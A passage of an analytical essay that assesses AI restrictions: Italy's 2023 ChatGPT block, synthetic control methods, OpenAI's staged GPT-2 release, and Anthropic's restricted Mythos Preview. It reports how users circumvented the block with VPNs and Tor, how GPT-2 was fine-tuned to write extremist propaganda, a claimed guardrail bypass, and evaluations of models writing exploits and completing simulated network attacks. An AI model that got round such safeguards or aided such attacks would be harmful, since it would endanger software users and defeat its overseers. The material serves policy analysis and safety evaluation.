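| GitHub users | 8,193 | 36,358 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Business days compared | 2 before, 2 after | 4 before, 4 after |
| Main measure | Publishing a release | Doing any of several kinds of coding work that day |
| How it groups users | With or without an organisation | Account opened before 2017, or since |
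| Main finding | Output down about 50%, then recovery | No clear change overall; newer users did more |

In the larger sample, about 23% of users did some coding work on an average day. The paper estimates that the block raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 2.1, so a large drop in overall output is very unlikely. Users with newer accounts, whom the paper treats as less experienced, became about 8% more likely to do some work, and project owners accepted more of their suggested edits. Experienced users' overall output did not clearly change, though they closed slightly fewer issues (a project's bug reports and to-do items).

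Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation changed along with their results. In 2023 they suggested that Italians had lost time looking for ways around the block. In 2024 they suggested that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down by giving wrong answers that they failed to notice, and cited a test in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong. Both explanations are plausible, and a reader who had seen only one of the papers could easily have believed its explanation.

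The second paper doesn't quite refute the first. It counts releases together with other work and gives no separate figure for them, so readers can't tell whether the original fall also appears in the larger sample. The two papers' results are also slightly similar. In 2023 the fall came mainly from older accounts, and in 2024 older accounts did slightly worse in an analysis that followed the same people on the same projects.

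The 2024 findings are not very stable either. The main estimates allow for Italian and foreign users already being on different trends. Without this allowance, the overall rise doubles to 1.2 points and becomes clearly different from zero. One placebo test, in which Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that the block had started a week early, is also a little worrying. Nearly all its estimates were close to zero, but the measure of accepted edits fell by 0.7 points for Italian users. The "after" days in that test, 27 to 30 March, are the "before" days in the real study. If those were bad days for Italian programmers, some of the later improvement may be a return to normal.

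Programmers also had ways to avoid the block. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout, so the studies measure the effect of losing one tool for a few days among people who had substitutes.

### Share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues studied the block's effect on the value of Italian companies. They matched 228 listed Italian firms by industry, size and profitability with 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. They then tested whether firms in the industries that could make most use of ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, did worse in Italy during the block.

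They estimate that these exposed firms lost about 9% relative to their foreign counterparts. Outside Italy, exposed firms did 4.7% better than other firms over those weeks, while in Italy they did about 4% worse. The difference between these two gaps, 8.7%, is the effect of the block if the Italian gap would otherwise have matched the foreign one. More than half of that difference comes from the good performance of exposed firms abroad.

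The block had no clear effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. Smaller and younger firms lost more, which Bertomeu and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping them catch up with larger rivals. As a placebo test, they looked at the day in August 2022 when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt. Exposed firms did no worse than others that day, so bad news about Italy doesn't seem to hurt them more in general.

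The comparison firms may also have been affected, since investors could have expected France or Germany to copy the Italian order. Bertomeu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only British firms for comparison and found similar results for share prices.

Still, a 9% loss is implausibly large for a month without a chatbot. If a firm's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing four weeks' profit entirely would reduce its value by only about half a percent. Investors must have feared longer restrictions on AI in Italy, or something else must have hurt these firms in April 2023. The share prices of exposed firms also did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the episode left lasting doubts about Italian regulation, which is possible, but we would also expect the loss to persist if something other than the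 block had caused it.

The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has a better design. It concentrates on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9%. It compares analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian firm, so news about the firm could not explain a difference between them. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block, and the effect was larger for those who appeared, from their earlier reports, to have used AI. This is probably the most convincing evidence that the block affected anyone's work.

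### The synthetic control method

Difference-in-differences is weak when no single untreated place resembles the treated one. A plain average of several untreated places may not be any closer. Synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed, systematically chooses how much weight each place gets in the average. The method has four steps.

The researcher first picks a pool of donors, which are places that did not have the policy and were not affected by it. Each donor gets a weight, chosen so that the weighted average follows the treated place as closely as possible in the years before the policy. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The researcher then keeps the weights fixed, continues the weighted average past the date of the policy, and estimates the effect as the gap between that average and the treated place. Placebo tests show how often gaps of that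 size appear by chance.

In this invented example, the policy starts after year 3, and the best weights are 2/3 for donor A and 1/3 for donor B.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (with policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Donor B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Synthetic control | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Treated place | 10 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

In year 1, for example, 2/3 of 8 plus 1/3 of 14 is 10. The same weights give 16 in year 4, when the treated place is at 11, so the estimated effect is −5.

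Difference-in-differences would also give −5 here, because all three places were growing by 2 a year. The methods give different answers when the donors have different trends. Suppose donor A had gone 10, 11, 12, 13 and donor B 10, 14, 18, 22. The same weights still reproduce 10, 12, 14 and predict 16, but the plain average of the donors now grows by 2.5 a year. Difference-in-differences, comparing the changes from year 3 to year 4, would give −5.5, because it assumes the treated place would also have grown by 2.5 when it had been growing by 2.

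The usual example is California's tobacco programme. In November 1988 Californians voted to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and to spend some of the money on anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales then fell quickly, but they had already been falling faster than in most other states. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) built a synthetic California from 38 other states, leaving out those that had introduced large tobacco programmes or tax rises. Only five states received any real weight: Utah (33.4%), Nevada (23.4%), Montana (19.9%), Colorado (16.4%) and Connecticut (6.9%).

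This combination followed California's cigarette sales closely from 1970 to 1988, but by 2000 California's annual sales were about 26 packs per person lower than the synthetic state's. From 1989 to 2000, they averaged almost 20 packs per person lower, or about a quarter lower.

For the placebo test, the researchers pretended that each of the 38 donor states had adopted the programme in 1988 and built a synthetic version of it in the same way. They then calculated the ratio of each synthetic state's error after 1988 to its error before. California had the largest ratio of the 39. If the programme had done nothing and California were no different from the other states, its chance of ranking first would be 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

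The number of donors therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. With two donors, the treated place would have the largest gap a third of the time by chance.

The California result also depends on the policy not affecting the donor states. Nevada borders California and has nearly a quarter of the weight. If Californians drove there for cheaper cigarettes, sales would rise in Nevada and therefore in the synthetic state, making the programme look more effective than it was.

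### Getting around the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a version of this method to test whether Italians tried to get around the block. People could do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, or with Tor, a free network that hides where its users are. The researchers collected daily figures for 25 EU countries, beginning about three weeks before the block. To predict what Italy would have done without the block, their version estimates the patterns that the other countries share and how strongly Italy normally follows each one, instead of using simple weights.

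On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the prediction, on an index that Google adjusts for each country's total searches. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

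The timing makes it very likely that the block caused the searches. But the index doesn't show how many people searched or whether they got around the block. The Tor figures measure behaviour more directly, but Tor has few users compared with ChatGPT, and the data don't show which of them were using the chatbot.

These results are also the only ones that bear much on what the Garante wanted. Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still giving OpenAI their data, so the block protected fewer people than its terms suggest. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many did so.

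### When the outcome is not the harm

The Garante was concerned about leaked conversations, unlawful use of personal data, false statements about people and children seeing unsuitable answers. Economists studying the block have measured code, share prices, analysts' forecasts and searches for VPNs. Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, use the same four weeks to study how many product reviews people write. None of these outcomes is a harm the order was meant to prevent.

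They suit the methods because they happen every day in every country and somebody records them. False statements about private individuals are far harder to count, since most of the people concerned never find out. Researchers can therefore estimate the harms of a rule like this one much more easily than its benefits, and a reader who adds up the published studies will get a picture biased toward the harms. The order could still have been worthwhile even if every Italian estimate were exactly right.

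Harms that are common enough to have a rate would be easier to measure. For example, data protection authorities receive many reports of leaks, so a researcher could study whether a new rule reduced them.

### A harm that has never happened

Supporters of AI safety policies often have a much rarer harm in mind, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people. Suppose one country requires developers to test their models for this danger, and 25 others do not. The outcome, deaths from such attacks, has been zero in every country every year.

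Synthetic control fails here even though the fit is perfect. No country has had an attack, so any set of weights gives a flat line of zeros, the same as the treated country's record. If there is still no attack anywhere three years after the policy, the gap is zero, and so is the gap in every placebo test. A careless analyst could report this as a precise estimate that the policy had no effect.

The data can't support that. Even if the tests eliminated a 1% yearly chance of an attack in each of the 25 countries, there would have been about a 47% chance of no attacks in three years without them. Seventy-five country-years without an attack rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only risks above about 4% a year, and a 4% yearly risk of thousands of deaths would be terrifying. Even that limit is optimistic, because it treats the countries as independent, and an attacker who could hit one might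 well be able to hit several.

The result would be no more reliable if an attack did happen. Suppose an attack kills 1,000 people in one donor country. The method would estimate that the policy prevented 300 deaths if that country's weight is 0.3 and none if it is zero. Every set of weights fits the earlier zeros equally well, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

Researchers can choose weights using other facts, such as income or the number of computers per person. Abadie and colleagues used facts of this kind alongside cigarette sales, and they could check whether those facts predicted smoking in California because they had nineteen years of sales data from before the programme. Nobody can make that check for an event that has never occurred. A researcher could instead study smaller harms that do occur, such as attempted break-ins, but would then have to assume that whatever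 reduces small attacks also reduces catastrophic ones.

### Worlds outside the data

Because the weights can't be negative and must add up to one, the synthetic place always lies within the range of its donors. If the treated place in the invented example had started at 20, 22 and 24, no permitted weights could have matched it, because the highest donor only reached 18. The researcher would see the poor fit and know to stop.

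Relaxing the rules on weights can force a match. A weight of 2 on donor B and −1 on donor A gives exactly 20, 22 and 24, and predicts 26 for year 4. But no donor has ever been above 20. If something stops growth at 24, it would not show up in the donors' figures, and the prediction would be wrong despite the perfect earlier fit.

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2006) studied this problem for statistical models in general. They proved that the further an imagined case lies from the available data, the more the answer can depend on the researcher's choice of model, even among models that fit the data equally well. They recommend checking whether the imagined case lies within the range of the observed ones, considering all its characteristics together. If it doesn't, the data alone can't answer the question.

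The Italian studies pass this check easily, because their comparison world is an Italy with ChatGPT, which France had at the time. A claim that a policy prevented an AI catastrophe needs a comparison world in which the catastrophe happens, or at least one in which people have an AI system more dangerous than any released so far, and no country has been in either position.

The synthetic control method needs places that a policy didn't affect, and some policies leave none. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which is partly why scientists had to simulate a world without it. When an AI company withholds a model from everyone, researchers likewise have no countries to use as donors. They can still look at how the model performed in tests and what happened after others built something similar.

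## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, released larger and larger versions over the following months, and published the full model in November. We can therefore look at what people did with it once the restriction was gone, which gives us evidence that doesn't depend on comparing countries.

### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 is a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could write several paragraphs of a fairly convincing news story from a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes. In *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2 and warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

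OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and kept the full model, its training data and its training code private. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it thought fewer would do so at first, which would leave more time to discuss the consequences.

In May OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release, publishing the remaining versions from smallest to largest. The versions differ in their number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherent text.

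| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | 8% | not tested |
| 355 million | May | 23% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 50% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 100% | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI measured between releases

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who asked people to judge news stories written by GPT-2. In their first study, a person picked out the best stories, and readers found about 66% of those from the 355-million version credible, against about 75% for the two larger versions. The second study, which produced the scores in the table, used an automatic filter instead of a person, according to OpenAI's full report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Automatic filtering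 is closer to how a spammer would work. Many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

The score rose by only 0.19 between the 774-million-parameter model and the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to publish the full model. This is a but-for argument, since it depends on what the last version would add to what people could already download. The argument is sound but limited, because comparing each version only with the one before makes each step look harmless, even though the score rose by 0.84 between May's version and November's.

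OpenAI also tested how well software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A better one reached about 95% on the largest. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of every 100,000 posts on a website, a detector that judged 95% of both kinds of post correctly would flag 95 posts by GPT-2 and 4,995 by people, so people would have written about 98% of the flagged posts.

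Third, OpenAI's staff looked for misuse on websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the press coverage, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. The people taking part seemed to understand little about the technology, and the staff found nobody writing code for an attack. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

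GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Solaiman and colleagues also admitted that they could not monitor governments or sophisticated criminals the way they monitored forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

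### Did staging hold anything back?

OpenAI's researchers claimed that the delay gave them time to study the risks at each model size and gave other people time to prepare. OpenAI did not claim to have stopped a particular attack. The delay could have reduced harm only if people who wanted to misuse the full model could not get an equivalent elsewhere and somebody used the time well.

The first condition concerns substitution, or whether others could build a similar model themselves. The day after the announcement, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, expected another organisation to succeed after at least a couple of months. He thought the most likely serious misuse was a disinformation campaign by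 a foreign power, which could easily afford to train a copy, so withholding the model would mainly stop people with little money.

In late August, about six months after the announcement, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replication of GPT-2 for anyone to download. They had no experience of language modelling, and they trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing that Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of their tests and argued that if two students could do this, many other people could too.

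OpenAI replied to such criticism in its August update, saying that nobody had yet published a full-size model, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The students released theirs before the month ended, but OpenAI's point was a good one about the first six months. Several groups could have published and did not, so something other than difficulty was holding them back.

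Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own full-size copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. This is good evidence that OpenAI's example, and the discussion it started, kept a copy offline. It is less clear how much that copy mattered, since Leahy said his version of the smallest model was weaker than OpenAI's. Other groups with copies may have kept quiet for commercial reasons.

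From late August the restriction could hardly have prevented any harm, because the students' copy was public and other developers had released larger models. OpenAI acknowledged this in November and said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

Critics thought the policy made the second condition, that somebody used the time well, harder to meet. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He and Howard thought the best tool against a model's fake text was the same kind of model.

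OpenAI had partly dealt with this in May, when it published about 250,000 sample texts from each version, including the full one. Researchers could train detectors on those without having the model. OpenAI's best detector also used a different language model, RoBERTa, which did better at the task than a version of GPT-2 of equal size. But detectors trained on text that GPT-2 produced with one setting often failed on text produced with another, and people without the full model could not try new settings or train it on new material, as an attacker could. The delay probably hurt defenders, though not as much as Cohen suggested.

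Hugh Zhang proposed public awareness as a different defence in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He argued that a technology that works by deceiving people loses most of its power once they know about it, as happened with Photoshop. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date, but it did not. His argument somewhat supports the announcement, because the publicity that many researchers mocked as hype also warned the public.

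### What nine quiet months can show

OpenAI watched for nine months and found no clear case of misuse. Suppose that the probability of a case is the same each month, p, and that months are independent. The probability of n quiet months in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that the data still allow at 95% confidence, we look for the value that would make such a quiet run only 5% likely:

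(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For nine months, p is about 28%, so even with a better than one in four chance of misuse every month, nine quiet months would not have been very surprising. This is only an upper limit. The real figure may be far lower, but we can't tell that from the quiet months.

The calculation also assumes that OpenAI would have noticed every case. If it would have noticed only half, the 28% limit applies only to those, and the limit on all cases doubles to about 57%. If it would have noticed fewer than about 28%, the limit exceeds 100% and rules out nothing.

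| Months with no case noticed | Upper limit per month if observers notice every case | If they notice half | If they notice one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | no limit | no limit |
| 9 | 28% | 57% | no limit |
| 36 | 8% | 16% | 40% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 5% | 12% |

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It gave the figure of 4% a year in the example of 25 countries that went three years without an attack. For nine months it gives 33%, which is a little too high, but for 100 months it gives 3%, which is almost exactly right. If observers notice only a fraction d of cases, the limit is roughly 3/(n × d), so watching twice as long lowers the limit about as much as noticing twice as many cases.

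OpenAI's main difficulty was detecting more of the misuse. Amateurs tend to discuss their plans on public forums, so its staff might have caught most of what they did, and nine months without detected misuse are some evidence about them. A government agency would not post its plans on a forum, so the chance of detecting its misuse, d, was close to zero. The nine months are therefore almost no evidence about the users Howard considered most dangerous.

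The nine months are also the wrong period for judging the full model, because OpenAI had not yet published it. When OpenAI decided in November to release it, the 774-million-parameter version had been public for less than three months. Three months in which the staff saw no incidents would rule out only a monthly risk above 63%, and only if they would have noticed every incident.

Staged release is attractive largely because each stage can work as a small experiment. If the 355-million-parameter version had caused a wave of fake reviews, OpenAI could have stopped there. But this only works if harm would show up before the next release and a smaller model's effects are a guide to a larger one's. Stages of about three months are long enough to reveal misuse that happens every few weeks, but far too short to reveal a disinformation campaign that somebody might run once in two years and that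 might take another year to expose.

### What happened after the restriction ended

OpenAI released the full model to the public in November 2019. If withholding it had been preventing a great deal of harm, harm should have increased after the release. Checking for such an increase is a stronger test than counting months without apparent harm under the restriction, because it comes closer to showing the baseline risk. Scientists got similar evidence about the effect of the Montreal Protocol when some Chinese factories resumed using CFC-11.

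Little visible harm followed, and nobody seems to have traced a serious disinformation campaign to GPT-2. If the risk of a serious case had been 10% a month and observers noticed everything, there would have been only an 8% chance of seeing no cases in the two years after the full release. At a monthly risk of 5%, the chance would have been 29%. Two years without a known case would therefore be fairly good evidence against a high risk, but it isn't enough to tell a modest risk from none.

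GPT-2 may have been dangerous in February, and the preparations of the next nine months may have made it safe by November. In that case, ending the restriction would look harmless because the restriction had worked. But the preparations were modest. OpenAI said that its detector, with 95% accuracy, was not accurate enough to use alone, and the public did not learn to recognise machine-written news in nine months.

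Another possibility is that people who wanted to misuse a language model soon had better ones. OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much stronger successor, in 2020. By 2024, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. GPT-2 was therefore out of date within a year or two, and a lack of visible misuse after that is weak evidence about how dangerous its release was.

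Misuse may also have gone unnoticed. A spammer who used GPT-2 to vary the wording of ten thousand messages would have left little evidence of it, and it would be surprising if nobody tried. This explanation is hard to rule out for small harms but much less convincing for a campaign big enough to affect an election, because many journalists and researchers look for those.

The simplest explanation, that GPT-2 added little to what bad actors could already do, still seems the best. People could write fake news themselves, and GPT-2's stories often contradicted themselves (in one, unicorns with a single horn had four horns a sentence later). Large websites also had a backup unrelated to OpenAI's decision, since they catch spam partly from signals that don't depend on who wrote the text, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

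Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, described a similar limit in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He said AI helps propagandists write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, getting the text in front of people in a way that seems credible. If that was true of 2024 models, it was surely true of GPT-2.

Lifting a restriction to test whether it was needed can be unsafe, because the decision may be irreversible. OpenAI can close a ChatGPT account, but it could not have taken back GPT-2 after thousands of people had downloaded it, even if the full release had caused harm.

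### Influence campaigns with much stronger models

The harms that OpenAI listed in 2019 have since appeared. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company had closed accounts linked to several covert campaigns, and that none of the campaigns had gained a significantly larger audience through its services. Most of the campaigns OpenAI has found since then have also had little effect, and few have scored above 2 on its impact scale of 1 to 6.

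OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described two campaigns that did much better. OpenAI rated a Russian campaign 5 and an Iranian one 4. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), they were the first it had rated as high-impact. The Russian group ran a research centre in Latin America under a fictitious leader called Mia Clark, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, it spread a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

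The Iranian group invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles, counting reprints, in about a dozen publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one of these publications had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The group's social media comments drew few likes or replies.

These campaigns show that OpenAI identified a real type of harm in 2019, because fake journalists with machine-polished articles are very close to what it described. But both groups used ChatGPT, which is far more capable than GPT-2, and they would have had the same tool in 2026 if OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 at once. The campaigns are therefore not evidence that GPT-2 could have caused this harm, or that the nine-month delay prevented any of it.

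Critics could say instead that even these campaigns owed little to AI. The research centre's local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced most of its published material. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. It had already noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such groups usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. It is therefore hard to say what a campaign would have achieved without AI.

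OpenAI's reports of low impact don't refute the 2019 decision either, because that low impact may partly reflect the company's own safeguards. It watches how people use ChatGPT and closes the accounts of propagandists it catches. It also can't see campaigns that run on downloaded models, which is how people would have used GPT-2. Its ratings measure how far a message spread, not whether anyone believed it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still uncertain whether they change public opinion.

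### The value of setting a norm

OpenAI also made its decision for a reason that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, which was to start practising for a time when it expected AI researchers to need rules for publishing risky work. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that if there weren't any, OpenAI would have to create them.

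Some researchers who doubted that the delay had prevented harm accepted this argument. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. By August, according to OpenAI, the company Hugging Face and a group from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly taken a similar approach with their own models. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator equivalent in size to models already public.

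Interest in staged release continued after GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that outside auditors would not fear losing access after an unflattering report. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report, described staging as a tactic that some experts recommend. She noted that it can fail, as when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service and the model leaked 12 days later. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 again gave some users access before others.

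The staged release of GPT-2 could have been valuable as a precedent even if the model was harmless. Suppose it made a later company five percentage points more likely to stage the release of a dangerous model, and that staging would cut that model's risk of causing harm from 10% to 2%. The precedent would then have lowered the risk by 5% of eight percentage points, or 0.4 points. That reduction is small, but it would be a large benefit if the harm were a catastrophe, and the downside was little more than a nine-month wait for the full model.

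The five points are also a counterfactual claim. Howard noted that computer security already had a custom of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details, and AI companies were about to gain strong commercial reasons for keeping their models private. Some later staged releases would therefore have happened anyway. Still, there is better evidence that the GPT-2 release affected other developers than that it affected harm, because developers such as Leahy publicly explained what they were doing and why.

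A precedent can also do damage. If people remember GPT-2 as a false alarm, they may take less notice of the next warning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI in February 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing up its claims, though it took no position there on whether withholding the model was correct.

OpenAI later seemed to treat its caution over GPT-2 as something of a false alarm. In a 2025 post quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it presented the GPT-2 decision as an example of caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Brundage said OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it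 learned at each stage, which is how it says it releases models now. He considers the caution necessary and responsible, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*.

Brundage seems right that the later outcome doesn't make the decision excessive. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use a model like this, waiting had little downside, and publishing was irreversible. But OpenAI's later description is fair if it means only that the model turned out to be less dangerous than the company had feared. In 2024, Clark compared the problem to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

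## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because the model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. This was a more concrete reason than OpenAI had for holding back GPT-2 seven years earlier. Researchers also have far more data than they had with GPT-2, because vendors publish many of the flaws they fix and security firms record which ones attackers use.

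### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". In the statement, which Willison quoted, the company said it hoped to eventually offer models this capable to everyone, but first wanted safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. Mosk (2026) writes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the skill emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and working without help.

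Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* described the aim as giving defenders "a head start". The twelve launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source security groups.

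At the end of April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to widen access from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It also released Fable 5, a version with guardrails, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed way to bypass the guardrails, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts. By October Anthropic was offering access again. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three access tiers for security professionals, all including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1.

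The tightest restriction therefore lasted about eight weeks, and anyone who claims it prevented harm should say during which period and how. Keeping the model from the public might have prevented attacks, and giving it to defenders early might have let them fix flaws before attackers found them. Either could be true without the other, and the evidence for each is different.

### How large was the lead?

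Withholding a model can prevent attacks only while attackers have nothing as good. The research group Epoch AI tried to measure Mythos Preview's lead in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill into one index and drew a trend line through the leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

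Those figures measure distance from a trend, and Mythos Preview was closer to a rival model than to the trend. In early April, Mythos Preview had the skill that the trend would reach in early November, while in late April, GPT-5.5 had the skill that the trend would reach in late July. The gap between them is about three and a half months of ordinary progress, but the two intervals overlap, so it could be much smaller or larger.

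Other tests gave similar results. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

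Some early comparisons understated Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 because they tested an early checkpoint. According to Epoch AI, that checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models.

Mythos Preview's lead over public models is clearest in writing exploits. No test was hard enough to measure its lead in finding flaws, and public models were already good at that. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (Vidoc Security, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could already do key parts of the work, though not yet reliably. But Vidoc used flaws that Anthropic had already published, and it is easier to find a flaw when you know there is one.

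Outsiders could not settle these questions because, as Lawfare pointed out, restricting access also makes a developer's claims hard to verify. But Anthropic did publish hashes of its descriptions of undisclosed flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so once the text is published, anyone can check that it has not changed. This is a good way to commit to a claim before anyone knows whether it is correct.

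### GPT-5.5 and the missing catastrophe

Some sceptics argued that Anthropic's caution was unnecessary. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and no catastrophe followed when OpenAI made it generally available, so they reasoned that Mythos Preview would presumably have been safe to release too.

Epoch AI discussed this argument on 11 June, seven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. By the calculation used for GPT-2, even two quiet months rule out only a monthly risk above 78%, and only if nobody missed an attack. "No catastrophe" is also a weak test, because a model could cause many ordinary break-ins without causing a catastrophe.

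In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives at least four other explanations for the lack of visible disasters. He had told his audience in April that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth, and later withdrew that as an overstatement. He still thought the lack of visible disasters was weak evidence.

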